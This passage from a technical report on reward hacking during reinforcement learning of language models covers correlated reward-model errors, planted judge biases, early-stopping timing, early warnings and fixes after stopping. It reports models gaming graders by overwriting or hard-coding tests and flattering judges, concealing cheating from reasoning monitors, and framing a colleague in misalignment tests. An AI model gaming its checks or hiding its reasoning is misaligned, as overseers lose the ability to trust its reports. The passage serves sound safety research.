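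The expert testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy either, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI later concluded that the testers' doubts about the update had pointed to a "blind spot" in its other measures. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of the automatic evaluations and the user trial.

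OpenAI published no figures for any of these checks and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. A shared preference for agreeable answers may plausibly explain the misleading user trial, but OpenAI's account does not prove it.

### Reward models that make the same mistakes

A second reward model is easy to add as a held-out evaluation, but it may have learned the same errors as the first. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how different two reward models must be before they make different errors. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

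The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. At the largest size, accuracy at judging summaries was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models disagreed about the outputs that optimization favored. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, and they overestimated the quality of each other's choices. Accuracy on ordinary data is therefore a weak predictor of whether two reward models will make the same mistakes late in training.

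The researchers then combined five reward models into an ensemble, which scores a response by averaging its members' scores or aggregating them in another way. When they sampled many summaries and kept the highest-scoring one, it beat the original model's output 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with one whose members also differed in pretraining.

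Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent every exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five that every member rewarded:

- A chat model put about half of its answers in list form, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- A summarization model doubled the length of its summaries.
- The same model also copied much longer passages from the source text.
- A model trained for factual accuracy wrote much shorter summaries.
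- That model also left out numbers, which made its summaries less specific.

According to the paper, ensembles capture uncertainty well on borderline cases but poorly on responses far from the training data, where all the members can extend a weak pattern in the same wrong direction. For instance, the preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and training turned this into a strong preference for length.

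The choice of evaluator also affected how much hacking was visible. The researchers scored the trained models with a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on that data. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as the KL distance grew. A developer who chose checkpoints with the larger T5 model might therefore have stopped too late, even though that model was more accurate than the training reward model and was never part of the training signal.

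### Planted biases in a judge

It is usually hard to tell how much of a score comes from a bias, because nobody knows the true quality of an open-ended answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this measurable by adding the bias themselves. In rubric-based training, a language model grades each response against a list of written criteria. The researchers used that grade as the clean reward and added a bonus whenever a second judge found a chosen feature:

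$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions.

They define onset as the first step at which the average gap between the biased and clean rewards passes one threshold and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature passes another. They smooth both curves, find this step under each of 12 pairs of thresholds, and take the most common result, with the earliest and latest giving a range. This definition differs from the 50% exploit rate in the growth equation, so the steps below aren't directly comparable with onsets from other studies.

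| Dataset | Bias | Onset | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |

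No hacking emerged in the other two settings, blessings on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect these features were too rare in those tasks for the model to find in time.

The odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps, is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A value below 1 means that the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers. Within each dataset, a lower ratio went with a later onset. Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude that training finds a bias sooner when the feature tends to accompany good answers. However, the highest ratios are close to 1, which means almost no association. The results fit at least as well with the idea that honest learning holds back features that accompany bad answers, and six runs are too few to decide between the two explanations.

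The study also compared the finished models on separate benchmarks. IFBench checks whether a model follows precise instructions, while Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare answers. These are the results for the VerInstruct runs:

| Model | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Clean reward | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
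| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for fixed format | 27.3 | 7.0 |

A developer choosing by Arena-Hard score would have picked the model trained to praise itself, which was the worst of the five at following instructions. The differences on Arena-Hard are small, though, and could be partly noise. In the HealthBench runs, Arena-Hard gave the self-praising model a lower score. The researchers suspect that some of the hacks matched the preferences of Arena-Hard's judge. Arena-Hard was not used in training, so this would be a blind spot that two separate judges shared by coincidence.

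### Selection compared with training

Even a flawed evaluation is usually safer to use for choosing a checkpoint than to include in the reward, because choosing a checkpoint gives little opportunity to exploit the evaluation's errors. A choice among 20 checkpoints can convey at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information about what the evaluation favors. If each checkpoint has a 0.1% chance of a flaw that fools the evaluation, the chance that the selected checkpoint has such a flaw is at most 20 times as high, or 2%.

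Training exerts far more pressure than selection. Raising an exploit's frequency from 1% to 99.9% of responses produces a KL divergence of 4.6 nats (6.6 bits) per response. Over thousands of steps, gradient updates can also build up behavior that no earlier checkpoint had, whereas selection can only choose among existing models.

Researchers on AI safety forums have debated whether this difference matters. One side holds that stopping on a criterion that receives no gradients is nothing like adding the criterion to the reward. A thought experiment from the debate, adapted here to reward hacking, supports this view. Suppose that only 10% of training recipes produce an honest model. A test passes 90% of honest models and 10% of hacking ones, but a hacking model needs only a slight change to pass. A developer who tries recipes at random until a model passes has a 50% chance of an honest one:

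$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1} = 0.5.$$

If the developer adds the test to the reward, hacking models will probably learn to pass it. Nearly every model would then pass, so the chance that a passing model is honest would stay around 10%. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, an OpenAI paper discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, reports a real case of this. Researchers penalized a coding model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without revealing it there.

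Critics reply that the advantage depends on the numbers. If only 1% of recipes work and honest models are just twice as likely to pass, selection raises the chance of an honest model to only about 2%. Failures may also be related, since the same people design all the recipes. And training on the test could sometimes make more models honest. The odds after a pass are

$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{hacking}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{hacking})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{honest})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{hacking})}.$$

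Suppose that training on the test raises the share of honest models from 10% to 50%, but 60% of hacking models now pass. The chance that a passing model is honest is then 60%, higher than the 50% from using the test only to select models. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that a measure is much more useful for evaluation if it plays no part in training, but tentatively favors training on some measures and reserving others for evaluation.

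Repeated use of an evaluation also adds selection pressure. A team that picks the best of 1,000 checkpoints from 50 runs uses up to 10 bits of information from it. With the same 0.1% chance of a flaw per checkpoint, and assuming independence, the chance that at least one checkpoint could fool the evaluation rises from 2% for a single run of 20 checkpoints to 63% for all 1,000. If the team starts each run from the best checkpoint of the last, 50 choices among 20 checkpoints can pass on up to 216 bits. Using the scores to adjust learning rates, data and rewards has a similar effect. The evaluation gradually becomes part of training, even though it never supplies a gradient.

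A more basic problem is that an evaluation that shares the proxy's errors from the start can be fooled without any selection pressure. The 2% limit assumes that few checkpoints have a flaw that fools the evaluation. If the proxy rewards such a flaw, ordinary training on the proxy will put it into nearly every late checkpoint. The human judges in Wen's study and the larger T5 model in Eisenstein's supplied no gradients, yet both overrated the trained models.

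One participant in the forum debate proposed measuring this directly by training two reward models on different samples of labels from the same gold model, then optimizing against one and using the other for early stopping. Researchers could vary the stopping model's data, for instance by adding unusual or especially difficult examples, and see which version stops training closest to the peak of the gold score.

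### Making the errors less alike

A useful held-out evaluation should draw its judgments from a different source than the reward does. Changing the reward model's random seed or making it larger helps little if the preference data stays the same. An evaluator from a different model family, with different data and instructions, is a better choice. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that even two reward models trained on separate halves of the data may be less independent than they look, because both can inherit errors from the same pretraining.

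Ensembles built to save computation have the same limitation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes earlier designs that add several small output layers or LoRA adapters to one shared network, and reports that the LoRA versions resisted hacking better. Because their members still share a pretrained network, these ensembles are better suited to improving the reward than to checking it.

Giving the evaluation more information can also make its errors differ from the reward's. In the reading task, a judge with the full passage and enough time could have checked the evidence instead of relying on the argument. For code, the evaluation needs kinds of tests that the reward lacks, such as large inputs and unusual cases. For chat, it should include at least one measure that doesn't depend on whether users enjoyed the answer.

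Averaging the evaluations can lose much of this variety. With $c=10$, an evaluation that gives an exploit 12 points of credit rises by 2 and one that gives it none falls by 10, so their average falls by only 4. A developer who tracks them separately sees a gap of 12 points, which is a good reason to read the responses on which the two evaluations disagree most.

Simple statistics can reveal an exploit without any judgment of quality. Response length, the share of answers in list form and the amount of copied text would have exposed several of the exploits that every ensemble member rewarded. These statistics should be compared with those of the starting model or the preference data, because each response may look reasonable on its own.

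An automated reader can look for changes that nobody thought to measure. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late responses in a training log, proposes a possible exploit and searches for the step where it began. The agent could see the overall scores but not the planted bonus. Its best version placed the onset within the reference range in four of six runs and missed by five and six steps in the other two. Two monitors that examined steps separately each missed three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so these results do not give a false alarm rate.

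One can also measure how much two graders' errors overlap. Suppose experts find 1,000 wrong answers, of which the proxy accepts 300 and the evaluation accepts 200. If the errors were independent, both would accept about 60. If both accept 180, then the evaluation accepts 60% of the wrong answers that the proxy accepts. The sample should include responses from late in training, since graders that differ little on ordinary responses can differ considerably on optimized ones.

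### Testing the evaluation with planted exploits

The credit $w$ is unknown for exploits that nobody has discovered, but a developer can estimate it for known ones before the run begins:

1. **Choose the exploits.** Include any from earlier runs, along with features that judges often favor, such as self-praise, particular words or a fixed format.
2. **Add each exploit to existing answers without changing their substance.** The average increase in score estimates $w$, because the true quality has hardly changed.
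3. **Make versions in which the exploit replaces real work.** For code, this could mean returning memorized outputs instead of computing them. For a reading task, it could mean an invented quotation. The change in score is now $w-c$, and expert ratings of the same answers give $c$.
4. **Compare the expected fall with the stopping rule.** If $c$ is 10 and the rule ignores drops below 6 points, $w$ has to be 4 or less. If it is higher, the evaluation needs a separate exploit count or a different judge.
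5. **Rehearse the whole procedure.** Add a small bonus for one planted feature to the reward of a trial run, and check whether the stopping rule selects a checkpoint from before the feature spreads.

The rehearsal may have to be long, because it tests the evaluation only if the exploit spreads. Self-praise took more than 450 steps to reach onset in both of its planted runs, and two of the eight settings never showed hacking.

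Planted exploits can also be easier to detect than those that arise in training. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier work had reported almost perfect results with this method on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the probe did little better than chance on the misleading programs from their own RLHF run. An evaluation that misses a planted exploit needs fixing before the run, but even if it catches them all, it may still miss exploits that arise in training.

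## When hacking spreads between two evaluations

Even an evaluation that can detect every exploit measures a model only at the steps where the developer runs it. In Prime Intellect's experiments, a planted word went from appearing rarely to appearing in half of all responses in about 20 steps. An exploit that spreads this fast can become widespread between two evaluations, or before a stopping rule that requires a second decline ends training.

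### How late a stopping rule acts

Suppose a developer evaluates every $E$ steps and ends the run after $k$ consecutive declines. Quality usually peaks somewhere between two evaluations. If it then falls quickly, the next evaluation shows the first decline, at most $E$ steps after the peak, and the other $k-1$ declines take another $(k-1)E$ steps. The delay $D$ between the peak and the stop is therefore

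$$(k-1)E \le D \le kE.$$

In a 100-step run with an evaluation every 15 steps, a rule that stops training after two declines does so 15 to 30 steps after the peak. If quality falls slowly at first, the first evaluation after the peak can still score higher than the previous one, and the delay can reach 45 steps.

The next table shows exploit rates and gold pass rates when an exploit takes 20 steps to grow from 3% to 50%. The exploit rates follow the GRPO growth equation. The gold pass rates are based on two invented figures: responses that don't use the exploit pass 26% of the time at step 30, and their pass rate rises by 3 percentage points per evaluation.

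| Step | Exploit rate | Gold pass rate | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 26% | New best |
| 45 | 3% | 28% | New best |
| 60 | 22% | 25% | First decline |
| 75 | 90% | 3% | Second decline, run ends |

True quality peaks around step 50, and the run ends 25 steps later, when nine responses in ten use the exploit. The developer still has a usable model only because the checkpoint from step 45 was saved. A patience of 1 would have ended the run at step 60 with the same checkpoint. When hacking spreads this quickly, early stopping saves computation, but the developer relies on the saved checkpoint for protection from the exploit.

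Some training set-ups delete old checkpoints to save space. Keeping only the latest two would have lost the good model here, since at step 75 those are from steps 60 and 75. A stopping rule with a patience of $k$ requires keeping at least the last $k+1$ evaluated checkpoints, and more if it ignores small drops. The first drop in the table is 3 points, about one standard error with 500 separate questions per checkpoint. A rule that ignored drops below 6 points would have counted step 75 as the first decline and continued to step 90.

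### Choosing the spacing

For the alarm itself to come in time, enough evaluations have to fit into the ramp, the stretch in which the exploit grows from a detectable rate to an unacceptable one. If the ramp lasts $L$ steps, it contains at least $L/E$ evaluations, rounded down, wherever it begins. Getting $k$ warnings before it ends therefore requires

$$E \le \frac{L}{k}.$$

If each result arrives $d$ steps late because training continues during the evaluation, the limit becomes $(L-d)/k$. Guaranteeing two warnings during a 20-step ramp requires an evaluation every 10 steps, or every 8 if results arrive 4 steps late. A spacing of 15 steps guarantees only one warning.

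The length of the ramp depends on where the developer draws its two ends. With the function $f$ from the onset estimate and an effective growth rate $\eta$, growth from a rate $a$ to a rate $b$ takes

$$L = \frac{f(a)-f(b)}{\eta}$$

steps. At the growth rate in the table, going from 3% to 50% takes 20 steps, but going from 3% to 10% takes only about 10. Two warnings before the exploit reaches 10% would need an evaluation every 5 steps. Halving the learning rate should double these intervals. The widening intervals that suit a gradual decline work badly here, because an evaluation at step 60 would have its successor at step 90.

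A full gold evaluation every 5 steps takes a lot of resources, but training produces new responses at every step that can be checked for hacking. A run with 256 responses per step generates 1,280 in 5 steps. If 3% of them used an exploit, there would be about 38 examples. Deng and colleagues ran each program produced during training against trusted tests as well as through the loophole, labeled it as correct, hacking or other, and recorded the hacking rate at every step.

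For code, this can shrink the gap between measurements to a single step, though it requires running some extra tests and keeping their results out of the reward. It also catches exploits that nobody has listed, since they pass the proxy and fail the trusted tests. For chat, a trustworthy check of every response is rarely practical, so it still matters how often the gold evaluation is run.

### When the exploit rate falls first

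Even with frequent measurements, a developer can mistake a falling exploit rate for a sign of safety. In Wu and Tang's coding runs, the models first tried to rewrite the tests and mostly failed, returned to honest solving between about steps 10 and 25, and then found a rewrite that worked. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also ended up with high hacking rates in the same environment, at 79.0% and 75.2% respectively.

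A developer who compared steps 5 and 20 would have seen fewer attempts to hack and more honest solutions. However, the attempts had become rarer because they weren't earning reward, and the loophole remained open. Any rewrite that passed would still have earned the full reward at step 20.

The total share of responses with rewritten tests can fall while the dangerous kind becomes more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of responses at the start contain rewritten tests that still check the answer, and 0.2% contain tests that only print a message. By step 20, the first figure has dropped to 5% and the second has risen to 1%. The total has fallen from about 40% to 6%, but tests that only print a message, the version that works as an exploit, are five times as common. Wu and Tang suggest another explanation, that honest attempts taught the models what kind of output passes. Their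 results don't show which explanation is right. Under either one, it helps to break the count of successful exploits down by method.

In Deng and colleagues' second environment, the prompt showed some of the tests. At first, wrong programs that happened to pass these tests were fairly common, and obvious hard-coding of the expected answers was much rarer. Hard-coding nevertheless came to dominate, plausibly because it works on many problems, while a mistaken algorithm passes only on the problem it was written for. One program for counting the ways to color a grid returned hard-coded answers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size.

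Wu and Tang also tested why the models went back to hacking. They suspected that honest solving earned too little reward, so they capped the number of correct responses that could contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10, out of 256 responses per step. In both models, lower caps shortened the honest phase and made successful hacking begin earlier. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of easy and hard problems, because the problems stayed the same and only the amount of honest reward changed. It also agrees with the growth equation, in which honest successes slow an exploit's growth.

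A fall in the exploit rate is therefore more reassuring when honest solutions earn a large and growing share of the reward. If the honest pass rate stays at a few percent, the developer should expect the model to return to the exploit once it finds a version that works.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in several long runs, models learned to hack, collapsed to almost no reward, and then learned to hack again more robustly. The researchers have no explanation for this and think it may be a fault in the training process. Unlike Wu and Tang's models, these had already hacked successfully before the exploit rate fell.

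### Sudden shifts between model sizes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, documented sudden drops in true reward before reinforcement learning on language models became common. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic control, a pandemic response, an Atari game and insulin dosing. True reward dropped for five of the nine, abruptly for four of them.

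In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway and was rewarded for a high average speed across all cars instead of short commutes. Agents with smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain network size, agents stopped the car on the ramp. This let the highway traffic move faster, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped car never arrived.

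These abrupt changes appeared between separately trained models of different sizes, not between two steps of one run. Pan and colleagues varied the length of training only in the Atari game, where true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. A developer therefore can't use their results to decide how often to evaluate. But the results suggest that a schedule tested on a small model may not suit a larger one, since the larger model may find an exploit that the small one never used.

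Early correlation between proxy and true reward did little to prevent reward hacking either. Pan and colleagues compared a checkpoint from the first 1% of training with the one that reached the highest proxy reward. In most cases, the two rewards were strongly correlated at both checkpoints, though somewhat less at the later one, and reward hacking still occurred.

The researchers then tried to detect bad models by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where 50% is chance. On the pandemic task, one detector scored 45% and another 88%. A developer could make a similar comparison with a saved checkpoint, but would first need to know which measure of distance works for the task.

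### A warning before visible hacking

A model may learn what its grader accepts well before it starts exploiting the grader. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested this by questioning models at successive points in training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems whose incomplete tests left three exploits open. One was to return an object that compares as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeds.

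At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of problems and submitted solutions and asked three things about each one:

- Does this solution really solve the problem?
- Would a limited evaluator accept it?
- Is there a specific way in which it could pass while failing the task?

Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5. Beigi and colleagues calculated the share of known hacks for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions. This report calls that share the capability score. It measures what the model can explain when asked, whereas the exploit rate measures what the model does when solving problems by itself.

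The abilities crossed a threshold of 0.25 in sequence: judging correctness at about step 27, predicting the evaluator's verdict at step 47, and explaining the exploit at step 103. The combined capability score passed 35% near step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as an exploit rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began around step 164.

The capability score also added information to the current exploit rate. Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 checkpoints from before onset by both measures and looked at the exploit rate 20 steps later:

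| Current exploit rate | Low capability score | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Middle range | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that rarely hacked but had a high capability score were hacking more 20 steps later than checkpoints that hacked often but had a low score. A developer who looked only at the current exploit rate would have judged the wrong group riskier.

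A lead of 40 steps is long enough to be useful. By the spacing formula, evaluating at least every 20 steps would guarantee two warnings in that time. In another test, Beigi and colleagues removed the internal activity associated with the three abilities. The exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without the flawed evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. So the abilities appear to contribute to hacking as well as precede it. The internal signal that Wu and Tang tracked distinguished hacking responses from others very well, but it rose with the hack rate rather than before it.

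Reading the model's ordinary reasoning reveals less than asking it direct questions. About a third of the exploit knowledge that the questions revealed was missing from the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems. The UK study also found that a KL penalty could lead models to write as if they were solving a problem honestly and then submit a hack, although it tested this in only a few runs.

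The early warning still needs testing elsewhere. The 35% threshold comes from the same runs in which it is used to predict the onset of hacking, and checkpoints from one run are not independent tests. The questions also suggest that the evaluator may be limited. The set of examples has to include known hacks, so it is unclear how well the method would work for an exploit nobody has seen.

A threshold set on one model may not apply to another either. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a capability score of 82% but hacked only 48% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 78% and hacked 65% of the time. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters stayed at about 10% on both measures. The capability score is probably best used to track one model over time, starting before training.

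The gold evaluation gave an even earlier warning in the main run, where the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%. Before hacking became common, the model increasingly wrote programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. If the decline was steady enough to stand out from noise, a rule that evaluated every 15 steps with a patience of 2 could have stopped the run more than 30 steps before sustained hacking began. The timing problem is therefore most serious when an exploit takes over without honest work declining first.

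### When wider misalignment appears

Training can also change a model in ways that an exploit count doesn't measure. According to the UK study, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to hack the company's production coding environments went on to behave badly in unrelated tests. The misalignment appeared after the models discovered the hacks, which would favor keeping a checkpoint from before that point.

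The UK researchers tried to reproduce this with four open models, two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. In one set-up, the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. In the other, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the exploits. All four models learned to hack in the first set-up under most KL penalties, but only the Olmo models did in the second.

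Wider misalignment was much less consistent. The strongest effects came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague. Two Olmo 7B runs that differed only in random seed framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time, while two Olmo 32B runs did so 25% and 15% of the time. The study's overall misalignment scores for these runs, which combine several tests, ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%.

The replication provides little evidence about timing. The researchers tested every checkpoint for misalignment in only one run. In the others, they tested only a checkpoint from right after hacking peaked, which can't show whether misalignment had started earlier. Some of the misalignment came from before reinforcement learning, since training on the synthetic documents alone raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. The Olmo 7B control, trained with the exploits disabled, also became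 slightly more misaligned.

Beigi and colleagues tested every saved checkpoint with questions unrelated to coding. Sustained hacking began about 40 steps after the capability score started to rise, and misaligned answers began to increase after about 45. Stopping well before either began would have avoided most of both in that run, but the shared timing is a correlation within a single training environment.

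Results from other open experiments also differ on how far hacking spreads. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B in many different hackable coding environments. The models also hacked in new environments with a different structure, but did not show the severe misalignment that Anthropic described. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to prevent hacking from causing wider misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B by first training it on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model still became misaligned after it learned to hack.

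### Whether a checkpoint from before onset is clean

A checkpoint saved before onset can still use the exploit often, because "before onset" can mean only that the exploit rate is below 50%. With a 20-step ramp, a checkpoint saved 5 steps before onset would already use the exploit in about 22% of responses, and one saved 10 steps before would use it in about 10%. A developer who wants to release an earlier checkpoint therefore needs to set a limit on its exploit rate as well as choose one from before onset.

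Training can be most of the way to onset while the exploit rate is still low. The table is for an exploit that starts at 0.1% of responses and grows as fast as the one in the earlier example, so it would reach half of all responses after 115 steps.

| Exploit rate at the checkpoint | Steps left until 50% | Share of the way to onset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 115 | 0% |
| 0.3% | 66 | 42% |
| 1% | 36 | 69% |
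| 3% | 20 | 83% |
| 10% | 10 | 92% |

When the exploit appears in 1% of responses, it looks minor, but training has already done more than two-thirds of the updating needed for it to take over. An ordinary sample can miss the exploit completely, since finding none in 500 responses is compatible with a rate of 0.6%, which is about 60% of the way to onset in this example. Several of Khalifa and colleagues' contaminated models had this kind of hidden vulnerability before reinforcement learning began.

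The model may also be able to exploit the grader by then. In Beigi and colleagues' main run, the gold score peaked near step 100. By that point, the model's ability to judge correctness and to predict the evaluator's verdict had both passed their thresholds, and its ability to explain exploits was about to. An early-stopping rule could have chosen a checkpoint that rarely hacked but had already learned a good deal about the evaluator. This isn't a defect by itself, since learning what the tests check also helps a model write correct programs.

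The same study shows that a low exploit rate can be weak evidence about whether a model hacked earlier in training. At step 180, when the model was hacking about 40% of the time, the researchers replaced the flawed reward with the complete tests. Hacking dropped to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the capability score stayed near 73%. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed reward. Hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, whereas reaching that rate had taken 164 steps in the original run.

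Beigi and colleagues link the fast return to the capability that remained, but the exploit rate alone could also account for it. If the original model started with an exploit rate of about 0.09%, the growth equation would predict the same two times, 164 steps from that rate and 22 steps from 3%. The test also used a model that had already hacked heavily, so it doesn't show that a checkpoint from before onset would start hacking as quickly.

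A developer can better judge how clean the candidate is by comparing it with the starting model than by looking at its exploit rate alone. The comparison should give both models the same prompts and cover the exploit rate, answers to direct questions about known hacks, and some behavior outside the training task. If the candidate's exploit rate has clearly risen, the developer can consider the previous checkpoint. In the earlier example, going back from step 45 to step 30 would cut the exploit rate from 3% to 1% but also lower the gold pass rate from 28% to 26%. Going back to the starting model would remove everything this run added, but not the effects of earlier training.

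## What to do after stopping a run

When a run ends early, the developer has a saved checkpoint and a flawed reward. They can release the checkpoint as it is, or change the reward and continue training. Resuming with the same reward takes the least effort, but it usually leads back to the same exploit.

### Why resuming repeats the problem

Going back to an earlier checkpoint lowers the exploit rate, but the exploit still earns just as much reward. In the earlier example with a 20-step ramp, the model used the exploit in 1% of responses at step 30 and in half of them around step 65. A developer who resumed from step 30 should expect the exploit rate to reach half again about 35 steps later, with the best checkpoint again near step 45. Halving the learning rate would double the delay to about 70 steps, but the model would learn no more of the intended task in that time.

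A new random seed changes the order of the problems and the responses the model samples, so a second attempt takes a different path. How much this helps depends on the task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with ten seeds on each of several sets of programming problems, leaving open a loophole that let the model overwrite the tests. All ten runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with six on the easiest set, where hacking started about 70 steps later on average.

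Those runs all began from the original model. If each attempt on the easy set has a 60% chance of hacking, three attempts have a 78% chance of producing at least one clean run. A resumed run would probably do worse, because it keeps whatever the model has already learned of the exploit. On the hard set, further attempts would mostly waste computation.

Resuming with the same reward does make sense after a false alarm, for example when the gold score had only levelled off and fresh prompts show no decline. Otherwise, the developer has four main choices:

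| Choice | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Release the saved checkpoint | A model that is already good enough | Gives up any further improvement |
| Repair the reward and train again | A specific flaw in a program, such as writable tests | Other flaws may remain |
| Retrain the reward model on new samples | Gradual decline under a learned reward | Needs new, trustworthy labels |
| Penalize the exploit | An exploit that is easier to detect than to remove | Detection errors also punish honest work |

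### Releasing the saved checkpoint

If the checkpoint passes the checks for hidden hacking, releasing it can work as well as using more elaborate methods. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 chat prompts. It compared ordinary PPO with eight methods meant to reduce hacking and evaluated ten checkpoints from each run. The table shows win rates for some of the resulting models against the model from before reinforcement learning on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, adjusted for answer length.

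| Training method | Best checkpoint | End of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 70.5% | 0.1% |
| Clipping unusually high or low rewards | 70.6% | 0.0% |
| Averaging the weights of several reward models (WARM) | 70.0% | 60.7% |
| Rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 (Minmax) | 69.0% | 67.0% |
| Preference As Reward (PAR), the paper's own method | 69.4% | 70.8% |

Ordinary PPO ruined the model by the end of the run, but its best checkpoint was about as good as the other methods' best checkpoints. Differences of a point or two are probably noise. PAR's best checkpoint, which the researchers chose using separate prompts, even scored lower on the benchmark than its last one.

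DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, judged both the prompts used for selection and the benchmark. An exploit that DeepSeek-V3 overrated could therefore have raised both scores.

### Making the stopping point less critical

PAR did not produce a better model than early stopping, but it made the choice of stopping point matter much less. It replaces the reward model's score $r$ with

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\bigl(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m}\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

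where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m}$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Each term is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference.

The function rises steeply at first and then flattens. Moving from the reference's score to 1 point above it adds 0.23 to the reward, while moving from 5 points above it to 6 adds only 0.004. Very high scores, where the reward model is least reliable, therefore add almost nothing extra to the reward. In the ordinary run, hacking began once the average score reached about 6, a level that the PAR run never exceeded.

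Fu and colleagues also continued training with the three best methods for a second pass through the data. Minmax and WARM deteriorated, while PAR kept a high win rate. The researchers still expect hacking in any run that lasts long enough, so PAR gives a developer more time, but the developer still has to stop the run. PAR normally uses ten reference answers per prompt, but one worked about as well.

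PAR is less useful under GRPO, which showed no hacking in this set-up even without PAR. It also can't help GRPO when the reward has only two values, such as pass or fail, because reshaping the values only changes the gap between them, and GRPO cancels out that change.

### Repairing the reward and choosing where to restart

When the flaw is in a program, the best repair is usually to close the loophole, such as by removing write access to the tests. The developer can then resume from the saved checkpoint, or even from a later one. When Beigi and colleagues repaired their reward, hacking was quickly suppressed even in a model that already hacked heavily. But the model kept most of its knowledge of the exploit, so an earlier checkpoint is still safer to resume from.

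A learned reward is harder to repair because it has no single faulty line of code to correct. Developers often use **iterated RLHF** instead. They collect judgments of the latest model's answers, train a new reward model on those judgments and run reinforcement learning again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works over four rounds.

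The experiments used a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and, in the main ones, a 70-million-parameter reward model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold evaluation. In every round, it labelled new pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the chat model then trained for 6,000 PPO steps. Nearly all settings used eight seeds.

The results depended heavily on where each round started:

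- **From the original model.** This was the most reliable choice. The gold score improved from round to round, although the gains became small after the third.
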